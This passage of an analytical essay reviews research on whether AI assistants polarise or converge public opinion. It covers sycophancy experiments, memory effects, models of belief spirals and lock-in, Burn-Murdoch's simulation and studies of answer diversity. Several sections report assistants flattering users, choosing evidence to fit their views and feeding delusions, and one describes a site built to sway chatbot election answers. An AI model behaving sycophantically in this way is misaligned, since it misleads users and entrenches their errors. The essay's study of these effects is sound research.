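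In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested assistants that favoured one side of an issue. They gave each of 148 new participants an assistant that either agreed or disagreed with the attitude the participant had just reported. They instructed the assistant to favour that side and limited it to neutral documents and documents from that side. The 75 chat users from the first experiment served as the neutral group, for a total of 223 participants.

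| Average result | Agreeing assistant | Neutral assistant | Disagreeing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries toward own view (percentage points) | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Lean of essay toward own view (percentage points) | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Attitude shift toward own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with article on own side (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

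The first row is the best evidence that answers shape the next question. The groups differed only in the answers they received, and the group with the agreeing assistant asked questions that were a full standard deviation more one-sided than the neutral group's. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and then asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. The neutral group had taken part earlier, so its members were not randomly assigned. Participants were randomly assigned to the agreeing and disagreeing groups, and the gap between those two was even larger, at 1.19 standard deviations.

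The effect on attitudes was much weaker. People with the agreeing assistant moved about a quarter of a point further toward their own side, and the difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Bias ratings for the agreeing assistant were not reliably different from those for the neutral one, although people did notice when an assistant was against them.

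An assistant that disagreed with users was a poor remedy. It led to more balanced essays, but people's questions were almost as slanted as with the neutral assistant. Sharma and colleagues had to build an assistant that echoed users' views, so their results show what such an assistant would do. Audits can answer whether commercial assistants behave this way.

Some real conversations show an assistant leading the user onward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined extreme cases and found that 36 percent of the chatbots' messages contained a summary of what the user had said. The chatbots commonly restated the user's idea, called it important and suggested going further. When one user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might count against its being sentient, the chatbot offered to explore this "huge potential angle in both AI research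 and philosophy". These logs show how a follow-up can lead a user onward, but not how often this happens in everyday conversations, such as those about taxes.

### What memory adds

The participants in these experiments spent about 20 minutes on the study and started with an assistant that had no history with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of such a history, using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) reports that models often agreed more with this context, and that short memory profiles produced the largest increases in three of the five models. But the context did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, and memory profiles did not increase it in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because Llama was bad at writing them.

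In the stress test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user profile raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points, but the effect weakened when 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) separated the profile from the question. Earlier personal conversation also increased agreement, even when it came from a different person. Part of the increase may therefore come from the personal tone of a conversation rather than from what the assistant knows about the user.

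Even a small tilt toward the user's beliefs could matter if it accumulates. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that a user without confirmation bias can still go wrong if the assistant picks evidence to fit what the user has said and the user mistakes that evidence for a fair sample.

Suppose any given study of immigration supports Anna's belief about wages with probability 0.6 if the belief is true and 0.4 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each supporting study should multiply her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She starts 60 percent sure, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. After her assistant shows her five supporting studies, her odds are 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 to 1, so she is 92 percent sure. Her brother-in-law starts 40 percent sure of the same belief and falls to 8 percent after his assistant shows him five studies against it. The gap between them has grown from 20 points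 to 84, although both reasoned correctly and every study was real.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models the conversation in rounds. In each round, the user states an opinion, and a sycophantic bot chooses the reply that will most increase the user's confidence in that opinion. The belief it strengthens depends entirely on what the user says, so small initial differences between people can grow.

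These models show that a spiral is possible, but the result depends on their assumptions. If Anna knew that the assistant had chosen the studies to please her, she would have no reason to become surer. She would also hear about the other five studies from her brother-in-law on Sunday. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) found in 300 simulations that paranoia on each side of a conversation increased paranoia on the other. However, GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, so the simulations are weak evidence of how people would react.

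### Why broader answers worked better than reminders

If the cycle starts with a slanted question, one might break it by getting users to ask better questions or by having the system answer more broadly than they asked. Leung and Urminsky tried both approaches.

In six studies, 1,658 people were randomly assigned opposite Google searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. The search results could also affect what people did. Among students at a Dutch university, 52 percent of those who had searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

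Asking users to correct for this themselves had limited success. Having people make a second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs. Having them consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs cut the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups by about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. However, few people would do this without being prompted.

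The researchers then tested the effect of changing the system by asking 793 people to question a chatbot about how age affects mental abilities. They instructed one version to give the most relevant and accurate answer and the other to cover pros and cons and several perspectives, each in about 250 words. People who got the broad answer ended up with a view of ageing minds that was 0.58 points more positive than that of people who got the narrow one. Both groups found their answers equally useful and relevant. Similar experiments with a custom search engine had similar results.

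A likely reason for the difference is that most users don't know they have asked a slanted question. Across the studies that asked about motives, only 5 to 11 percent said they were looking for confirmation. A broader answer gives people information they haven't seen, while a reminder makes them imagine it and they have to remember to do so every time. In another test, Leung and Urminsky told people that they were looking at results for caffeine's benefits, its risks, or both, but showed everyone the same balanced page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, so people were responding to the content of the results rather than the label.

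This is good evidence that broader answers change beliefs, but not that they bring opponents together, because a higher average could mean that everybody moved the same way. A caffeine experiment with 751 people was a more direct test of whether opponents move closer. Half searched Google in their own words and half used the phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who had started one point apart ended 0.64 points apart on average if they used their own words, and 0.55 points apart if they used the broad phrase. The slant of people's search terms accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64 points.

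On these numbers, slanted searching slows people's movement toward each other but doesn't drive them apart. Some of the apparent convergence is probably noise in how people rate their beliefs. Leung and Urminsky claim only that narrow searches limit how far people update, a much milder effect than the spiral in the mathematical models. They also mostly chose topics on which people were willing to change their minds. They avoided mentioning Joe Biden in the study of ageing so that party loyalty would not interfere, and they expect smaller benefits on more polarised questions.

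### The same narrowing without politics

An experiment on finding something to do in New York suggests that chat can narrow a search even without flattery, personalisation or a disagreement to avoid. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people from New York and New Jersey to choose an event from several thousand on Ticketmaster. Some participants could win tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. One group used ordinary menus and a search box, another could only type requests to a chatbot, and a third had both.

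The catalogue had three broad categories: music, sports, and arts and theatre. On average, people with menus searched in 1.87 of them, people with both tools in 1.62, and people with only the chatbot in 1.10, so most people in the chatbot-only group never left the category they started with. They also made about twice as many requests as people with menus did for things the catalogue didn't have. One user, for example, asked for "food related events".

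Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber because people ask for what they think exists, and the system returns the closest matches. The chatbot had no information about its users and did not infer their preferences. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini, but the models affected only the wording of the replies, not the lists of events. Among people with no particular event in mind, the chat group valued their choice $15.89 less than the menu group. People looking for something specific did about as well with the chatbot as with the menu.

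The experiment is only loosely comparable to politics. The menu made exploring easier as well as more obvious, since moving from music to sports takes one click, while a chat user has to think of a new request. Preferences in sports and music also usually matter less to people's identities than political beliefs do. Still, the experiment shows that a completely honest assistant can leave people with only the topics they already had in mind. A chat window starts out blank, so it doesn't introduce users to subjects they would never have thought to ask about, as a newspaper does.

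### Can't users just ask for the other side?

Users can ask an assistant for the best opposing argument in one sentence, and there is evidence that such requests work. In one of the Google studies, people assigned to search for both the benefits and the risks of caffeine ended up with beliefs between those of the groups assigned to search for only one or the other. Users may be open to the idea, since 84 percent of the 101 people Leung and Urminsky surveyed were interested in a "Search Broadly" button. Users can also put pressure on companies. Urminsky noted on the Chicago Booth Review podcast that complaints about sycophancy had led OpenAI to promise changes.

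Users can avoid getting their own beliefs back, but they have to know when they need to. In Sharma and colleagues' study, participants whose assistant agreed with them did not notice that its answers favored their views. Links to sources did not help much. People clicked on fewer than one reference every two sessions, and their questions were just as slanted with the links as without.

People also seem to overlook mistakes they agree with. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked participants to use either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to find out how many openly LGBTQIA+ politicians held elected office in India and Ireland. Follow-up interviews suggested that ChatGPT users could accept wrong answers that suited their attitudes without checking them. The model was an old one that often invented facts, and the Indian part of the study used a convenience sample, so we can't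 infer from the result how common this is now. But the problem does not depend on the model, because people have least reason to check an answer that sounds right to them.

The event search adds a further difficulty, since people can't ask for a position they have never heard of. Anna can request the case against her view of wages, but she may not know that some economists think the whole argument should be about housing. In Nguyen's terms she is in a bubble, so hearing the missing argument could be enough. The operator could therefore provide it without her asking. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* similarly suggests that in political discussions a model should recognise the user's views and introduce alternatives when appropriate. As Leung and Urminsky acknowledge, broadening every answer would be a nuisance, since someone who asks when the Eiffel Tower opens does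 not also need to know its height.

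## The view that assistants draw people toward expert opinion

In early 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams, the journalist Dylan Matthews and John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that social media gave fringe views a large audience, and that assistants will draw people back toward mainstream and expert opinion. In their view, two people who disagree about immigration and each ask an assistant who is right will usually get the same answer, which they see as a hopeful sign.

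### Converging and diverging media

Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, starts with an argument on X about the death of Renee Good, whom an American immigration agent shot while she was driving in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the footage showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok said it did not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He isn't surprised, since their developers train them in much the same way on very similar text.

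Matthews distinguishes diverging media, which give people more, and more varied, accounts of the world, from converging media, which give everyone roughly the same account. The printing press was a diverging medium in the sixteenth century because it let readers compare texts that no monk could have laid side by side, and social media are one now. His best example of a converging medium is American network television from the period when three companies supplied nearly all the news. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of their three newscasts. He expects assistants to resemble network television, because an assistant treats everyone about the same until a user gives it context.

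Williams makes the more specific claim that large language models (LLMs) will move people towards expert opinion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the central thesis of his March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*: "LLMs are a technocratising force. They shift influence back towards expert opinion." Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to this essay. According to a long summary by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists by showing voters how many other people held views that elites had kept out of newspapers and television, and by making it easier to organise around those views. He doesn't blame populism on viral fake news. He compares assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts and explain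 them to citizens and policymakers.

He expects only an effect "at the margin", which puts him nearer to the sceptics than his thesis suggests. His reasons are that most people pay little attention to politics and that deeper political and economic forces matter more. He thinks governments would probably do much more to weaken right-wing populism by bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want.

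### Why assistants would favour expert views

One proposed reason is the training text. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* argues that models' default answers resemble the political consensus because the models rely heavily on sources such as Wikipedia. Experts, officials and journalists also write at length, which gives their views more weight in training.

This explanation works less well for assistants that search the web before answering, since anyone can publish pages for them to find. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI and runs to influence what chatbots tell people about the American midterm elections. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied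 on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but by the second round of tests it also frequently linked to the site. The citations show that filtering for reputable sources can work poorly when few other pages answer a question directly, though they don't prove that the answers took on the site's slant.

Another part of the argument is financial. Social media companies earn more when people keep scrolling, and anger keeps them scrolling. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that AI companies, by contrast, build their models mainly for businesses, and that lawyers, bankers and consultants have no use for a model that gets facts wrong. Williams likewise expects competition to reward the most accurate system. But a law firm will quickly notice an invented court case and may never notice a slanted paragraph about immigration, so this incentive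 is strongest where errors are easy to catch. MediaCat adds that AI companies want people to keep using their products too, and cites ChatGPT's "chatbaiting" as a sign that they will use familiar tricks to achieve this.

Companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Matthews thinks the prospect of paying large sums to people harmed by sycophantic chatbots is pushing developers to train the behaviour out, though he says he doesn't know this. The threat of a lawsuit is most credible in extreme cases, where a chatbot has fed an identifiable victim's delusions, and it doesn't extend to milder bias such as a slightly one-sided account of tariffs.

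Finally, Williams points out that an assistant can address a person's particular doubt about vaccines, and then answer ten follow-up questions, without getting tired or frustrated. He also thinks people resent being lectured by experts, who can seem condescending, and that an assistant delivers the same information "without such status threats". In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) hopes that citizens will use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, a task that now takes time and expertise.

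Patience may not help with people who distrust the whole system. MediaCat quotes an X user who had expected Grok to be a right-wing AI and found that it rejected a white nationalist claim. "Nothing has been more radicalizing", the user wrote. One angry post is weak evidence of how common this reaction is, but Nguyen would predict it from someone in an echo chamber.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

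Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the idea in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026. He used tens of thousands of responses to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. In an earlier analysis of the same data, he had found that the radical left and the radical right are over-represented among people who post on social media.

This time he had language models play the part of users. As UnHerd (2026) describes the method, he told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on the survey, and gave the other half no such instruction. Each then discussed political subjects with the mainstream assistants. To calculate a user's opinion after the conversation, he averaged the user's opening position with the assistant's response, giving the first a weight of 80 percent and the second a weight of 20 percent:

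new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × assistant's position

An extract from *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* in The Living Library gives results for four assistants. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged users toward the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly left but moved those on the far left toward the middle. Grok nudged users toward the centre-right, which moved most people right but moved the most conservative toward the middle. The pattern held when the assistants knew a user's politics. All four almost never agreed with conspiracy theories, such as claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines are linked to autism. These beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

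The result depends heavily on the averaging rule, as an invented example shows. Opinions run from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and three users are at −8, 0 and +8. One assistant always answers from −2 and another from +2. A third is partly sycophantic and answers from halfway between −2 and the user's opinion.

| Opinion before | After the assistant at −2 | After the assistant at +2 | After the partly sycophantic assistant |
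|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −6.8 | −6.0 | −7.4 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| +8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Gap between the outer two: 16 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 14.4 |

The first two assistants reproduce the pattern that Burn-Murdoch reports for GPT and Grok. But under this rule, any assistant that gives everyone the same answer shrinks the gap by exactly a fifth, whatever that answer is. Even the partly sycophantic assistant brings people closer together. An assistant that repeated each user's own position would leave the gap at 16, and only one that answered from a more extreme position than the user's would widen it.

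The simulation is much better evidence about where assistants stand than about what happens to people, because its claim that opinions would converge follows largely from the formula. It suggests that all four assistants give answers well inside the extremes of American opinion, and that they don't simply adopt a user's politics when they know them. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that assistants mirror their users, though audits that randomise what the assistant knows about the user are a more direct test.

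The formula also leaves out the main worry about sycophancy, which is that hearing agreement can make a person more certain or more extreme, as it did with Anna after her assistant showed her five supporting studies. In the formula, someone at +8 who hears an answer from +8 stays at +8. Experiments with real users are needed to find out how often agreement shifts people's views in this way.

### What the critics say

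UnHerd objected to nearly every step in a critique published a week later. Its strongest objection is to the 20 percent weight. Burn-Murdoch justified that weight by citing a study in *Science* on AI persuasion, but the study measured how far people's views moved after they talked to models instructed to persuade them. An assistant asked about rent control usually has no such instructions. People also differ in how open they are to persuasion, so a single weight for everyone is hard to defend. A smaller weight would reduce the size of the result without changing its direction. At 2 percent, for example, the gap of 16 in the table would shrink only to 15.7 with either of the first two assistants.

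UnHerd also doubts that a language model playing a voter can stand in for one. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) independently supports this doubt. It took simple quality checks that researchers use on human survey answers, adapted them for several leading models given an invented backstory in the prompt, and found several kinds of failure. Burn-Murdoch's formula reduces this problem because he didn't ask the simulated users whether they had changed their minds, but what those users say still affects the assistants' replies.

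The critique's charge that Burn-Murdoch is "completely ignoring" sycophancy is overstated. He says that his results hold after accounting for it, and that hardliners still move toward the center when the assistant knows their politics. A fairer criticism would be that his test could detect sycophancy only in the positions the assistant took, not its effect on users' confidence.

Matthews admits that sycophancy worries him most. He guesses that severe cases affect a minority of users who have given the model a lot of context, and that most people ask short questions with little context. The memory experiments in the previous section make this less reassuring, because an assistant that stores a profile of the user adds context even to short questions.

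Williams has a different answer, quoted fairly in a hostile blog post, From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026). He accepts that sycophancy and personalisation "introduce genuine biases", but still expects assistants to give people much more reliable information than most of the sources they would otherwise use. This is the right comparison, and it makes the dispute depend on what assistants replace. Kotran limits his own version of the thesis to people who turn to a chatbot instead of scrolling a feed. He cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 42 percent of American adults said they used chatbots to search for information, but that figure doesn't show what they stopped using. Someone who gives up a fringe feed for an assistant probably gains, but the typical reader in Flaxman and colleagues' study, who was loyal to one mainstream outlet, may not.

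### The centre, the experts and the truth

Burn-Murdoch describes the assistants' positions as "more moderate and expert-aligned", but the two qualities often don't go together. Expert opinion on whether vaccines cause autism is at one end of the scale, so an assistant that moved people to the middle would mislead them. From Arse to Elbow gives climate change as a similar case, in which news organisations undermined an expert consensus by airing sceptics for the sake of balance. Experts can estimate how immigration affects wages and rents, but how many immigrants a country should admit also depends on what people value, so there is no expert position to converge on.

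The result on conspiracy theories is good evidence that assistants side with experts where a question has a factual answer. The movement toward the political centre does not show this, and it is uncertain where the centre lies. From Arse to Elbow questioned Burn-Murdoch about his charts, which seemed to show most Americans to the left of centre, and concluded that the survey questions had been chosen to separate Democrats from Republicans. On the resulting scale, the far-left position was roughly that of Barack Obama. If this is right, a "moderating" nudge away from the far left could move people away from the Democratic mainstream.

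The same author thinks that the assistants' main effect is to marginalise views outside a narrow range, some of which will turn out to be correct, and notes that each assistant leans the way its owner might like. Matthews had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Grok, that even a model trained by Musk's company doesn't reflect Musk's politics. Both observations can be true, because Grok can give the same answer as its rivals about what a video shows and still lean further right on policy. An average can also hide wide variation, as UnHerd suggests when it objects to the label "centre-right" for a model that once called itself "MechaHitler".

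### Shared reality or conformity

Matthews acknowledges that convergence is not always good. Network television gave Americans a shared picture of events, but its reporters relied overwhelmingly on official sources, and he calls the consensus they produced "inherently limited and slanted". In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for editorialising in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South, though Smith could have said the same things without trouble a few years later.

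Someone who fears uniformity could tell the same story. Both sides picture something like the uniform assistant from the earlier example, which told all 100 people A, including 50 who had believed something else. Williams would ask whether A was better supported than what those 50 had believed, while a critic would worry about losing people who argue for B and C, even if A is the best answer available.

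Suppose that 100 people, each thinking independently, answer factual questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and that an assistant does so 90 percent of the time. If they all defer to the assistant, an average of 90 people are right instead of 70. But on one question in ten, all 100 are wrong together, which would practically never happen if they thought for themselves. Real people copy one another, so the example exaggerates the contrast, but the tradeoff is real. How good it looks depends on how much one values average accuracy and how much one values having someone who can spot the mistake. On questions of value, there is no comparable gain in accuracy to offset the loss of independent judgment.

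## The view that shared models make a population's ideas more alike

In the example of 100 people deferring to an assistant, the assistant was right 90 percent of the time whatever those people believed. Real assistants depend more on their users, because developers train new versions on people's writing and users' ratings, and many of those people have already read an assistant's answers. Some researchers fear that this feedback loop will make a whole population's ideas more alike and its shared mistakes harder to correct. An operator could steer the loop deliberately, but it could also narrow people's ideas without anyone intending it.

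Studies of individuals can miss this effect. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, summarises an opinion paper by computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California. They cite evidence that individuals often produce more ideas when they use a language model, while groups that use one produce fewer and less creative ideas than groups that pool their ideas without one. The paper's first author, Zhivar Sourati, expects the effect to reach people who never use an assistant, because they will feel pressure to think and speak like everyone around them.

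### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this fear into a mathematical model. Lock-in is a state in which a belief dominates a population and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Their examples are the false belief that the sun goes round the earth and the harmful acceptance of slavery. They predict that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lock in false beliefs.

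The model has N members, one assistant and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number, such as the effect of immigration on wages. In every round, each member makes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. The users never talk to one another, but they tell the assistant their current estimate and how sure they are of it. The assistant combines these reports and tells everyone the result, which each user then combines with their own measurements.

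How sure someone is depends on how much evidence they think they have, so it helps to count evidence in units of one measurement. The assistant weights users' reports by a factor λ1, and users weight the assistant's reports by a factor λ2. A factor of 0 means ignoring the other side's evidence, and a factor of 1 means counting it in full.

Each side mistakenly treats the other as an independent source. Anna's estimate already contributes to the assistant's answer, but she takes that answer as a separate opinion supporting hers, so she counts her own evidence twice. She becomes surer and reports this to the assistant, which treats her greater confidence as new evidence and passes it on to everyone.

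Suppose there are 100 users (N = 101), each with one unit of evidence, and both factors, λ1 and λ2, are 0.1. The assistant counts a tenth of each user's unit, for a total of 10 units. Each user then counts a tenth of the assistant's total, or 1 unit. Every user has sent out one unit and received one back, as if they had made another measurement. In general, each round trip multiplies the recycled evidence by (N − 1)λ1λ2, so the evidence grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

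| λ1 and λ2, with 100 users | (N − 1)λ1λ2 | What one recycled unit becomes after ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | About a millionth of a unit |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 unit |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 units |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | About a million units |

Below the threshold, recycled evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, recycled evidence grows exponentially, while each person still makes only one new measurement per round. New measurements soon have almost no effect, so the shared estimate stops changing and keeps whatever errors the early ones contained. Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate then has zero probability of ever settling on the true value.

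When both factors are 0.1, the group is exactly at the threshold and still finds the truth, so lock-in requires slightly more trust. Qiu and colleagues checked the result with 15 numerical runs at each of three values. At 0.9 the runs approached the truth, at 1.0 they approached it but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

### What the model assumes

The proof shows that the group will not settle on exactly the right value, but the error may be small. If 100 people make independent errors, the average of their first measurements is typically about a tenth as far from the truth as one person's measurement. The group could therefore lock in a nearly correct belief and be much too sure of it. Real misconceptions are more worrying because people share them, and averaging does not remove a shared error. The model leaves out shared errors because it assumes that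 everyone's measurements are right on average.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that isn't fixed, letting the two factors differ between users and change over time. Lock-in still follows if the changes are gradual and the product of the two factors, summed over all users, stays above 1 by some margin. But the theorem no longer applies if users catch the assistant making mistakes and lower their trust enough to bring the total below 1.

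*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant could earn a user's trust by staying close to their views. The user would then use the assistant more and be more influenced by it, and would stay tied to the preferences it learned earlier.

The number of users matters most. With a million users, factors of only 0.001 would reach the threshold. In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues caution against concluding that lock-in is almost certain for any popular assistant, because people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. They point out that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a private discussion with five friends.

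Lock-in depends on whether the assistant gives each user less weight as the number of users grows. If it treats all its users together as no better informed than one typical user, then λ1 = 1/(N − 1). The number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires λ2 > 1, which means that users give the assistant's evidence more weight than the assistant itself assigns to it. If the assistant instead gives every user the same weight however many there are, a large enough population will always cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate either factor for a real assistant, so we cannot use the model to determine which side of the threshold ChatGPT is on.

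The model also doesn't let users learn from one another. Anna's brother-in-law might break the loop by telling her about a study the assistant left out. But if he got his argument from the same assistant, talking to him would give her another chance to count the same evidence twice.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next ran a version of the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people whose starting beliefs came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The four topics were:

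- whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election
- whether population decline will benefit future generations
- whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down

The same model played an authority that the simulated people regarded as an expert. Each round, it read all their beliefs and sent everyone a combined statement. They then revised their beliefs according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored each belief from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end of the scale.

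On all four topics, the simulated people's beliefs ended up close together near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the topic of Ginsburg, they began in two opposing camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all held beliefs around 0.9.

The agreement is unsurprising, because the simulated people were told to consult and trust one authority and received no new evidence. The movement to an extreme is more interesting, because averaging the two camps would have brought everyone to the middle. Something else must have pushed the group toward one side, perhaps the model's own opinion or a tendency to favour the more popular belief. Because one small model played all the parts, any such tendency could affect every step. The simulation therefore shows how this model behaves in a loop with itself, and is weak evidence of what people would do.

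### Conversations before and after model updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT's models. It covers 167,062 users over 12 months, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same text as many others, since most of these probably came from automated applications.

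A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "economic resilience", for a total of about 5.4 million. Software then arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and broader clusters above them. The main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

To measure diversity, the researchers pick two concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest cluster that contains both. Closely related concepts share a small cluster, while unrelated ones meet only near the top of the tree. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and R is the average of T divided by the size of the shared cluster, then

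diversity = 1 − log R / log T

The diversity score is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000, R would be 1,000 and the score would be 0.5.

Qiu and colleagues asked whether diversity fell over the year, and whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on the topics people choose change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it.

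Over the year, the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Across all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. The trend turned downward at all three version changes the researchers could examine, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The result for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo change is fragile, because four of the five alternative measures showed no statistically significant shift, and one of those four pointed upward.

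The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check whether changes in who used the site explained the results. After they allowed for each user's identity, language and other characteristics, diversity was lower on all six measures after more updates. The difference was statistically significant on only two measures, and narrowly missed significance on the main one (p = 0.07).

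Qiu and colleagues call this "early-stage evidence". Other things may have changed around the same dates, and the researchers say they are not yet certain why diversity dropped. They suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

The measure also tracks the subjects people bring up rather than their beliefs about them, so a thousand users who argue about abortion from every side could score as low as a thousand who agree. An update changes much about a model besides what it has learned from its users, including what people find it useful for. The study is therefore consistent with a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that new versions learned narrower beliefs from users and passed them back.

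### Are assistants narrower than a web search?

Assistants could narrow what people know even without a feedback loop, if their answers are less varied than what people would otherwise have read. Andrew Peterson calls the long-run result "knowledge collapse", which he defines as a progressive narrowing of "the set of information available to humans" (quoted in Peter, Simperl and Devlin, *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). Assistants are easier to consult than alternatives such as libraries, so people who rely on them become less likely to come across ideas that assistants don't usually give. This could happen even if every answer were accurate and the neglected books were still available.

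Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how wide that range is. They tested 27 systems on 155 topics, including general subjects such as nuclear weapons, as well as historical events and public figures from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 differently worded prompts, such as a request for an essay. A language model then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and the researchers grouped claims that meant the same thing.

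Their measure converts entropy, used earlier in the example of the four assistants, into the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. The 50/30/20 split among three positions, for example, has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, equivalent to 2^1.49 ≈ 2.8 equally common positions.

GPT-5, the most diverse system, averaged 2,621 on this measure. The top 40 Google results for the same topics averaged 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages were a less complete sample of what a search could find. But diversity has risen over the past three years in every family of models except Qwen, most sharply in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. If the loop were already narrowing the knowledge stored in models, we would expect later versions to be less diverse than earlier ones.

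Letting models draw on web pages raised their average from about 940 to about 1,600. The benefit was larger for countries whose search results were more diverse, though all the searches came from the United States. In five of eight countries, the models' claims about local people and events reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language one, and the reverse was true in none of them. An English-speaking user who asks about Russian history may therefore get mostly the version written by English speakers.

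Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same claims, but smaller models' errors may explain part of the difference, because the measure counts both true and false claims. It also counts claims rather than the positions that benchmarks of viewpoint coverage try to identify.

Almost nobody reads 40 web pages or asks the same question 200 ways. A person who would have opened only the first search result could easily learn more from a good AI answer. The comparison is more relevant to a population, whose members might together have opened many different pages, though many no longer do. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, and clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of visits.

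*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Pew result, compares the sources used by AI systems and ordinary search. The researchers sent 11,000 real search queries to five systems: GPT-4o mini with and without web search, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity's search running on a Grok model, and ordinary Google Search. GPT-4o mini with search typically cited three sources, while a page of Google results has nine or ten links. Only a quarter of the 100 sites it cited most often were also in Google's top 100, compared with 68 percent for AI Overviews. GPT-4o mini with search almost never cited social media, which made up 13 percent of Google's results.

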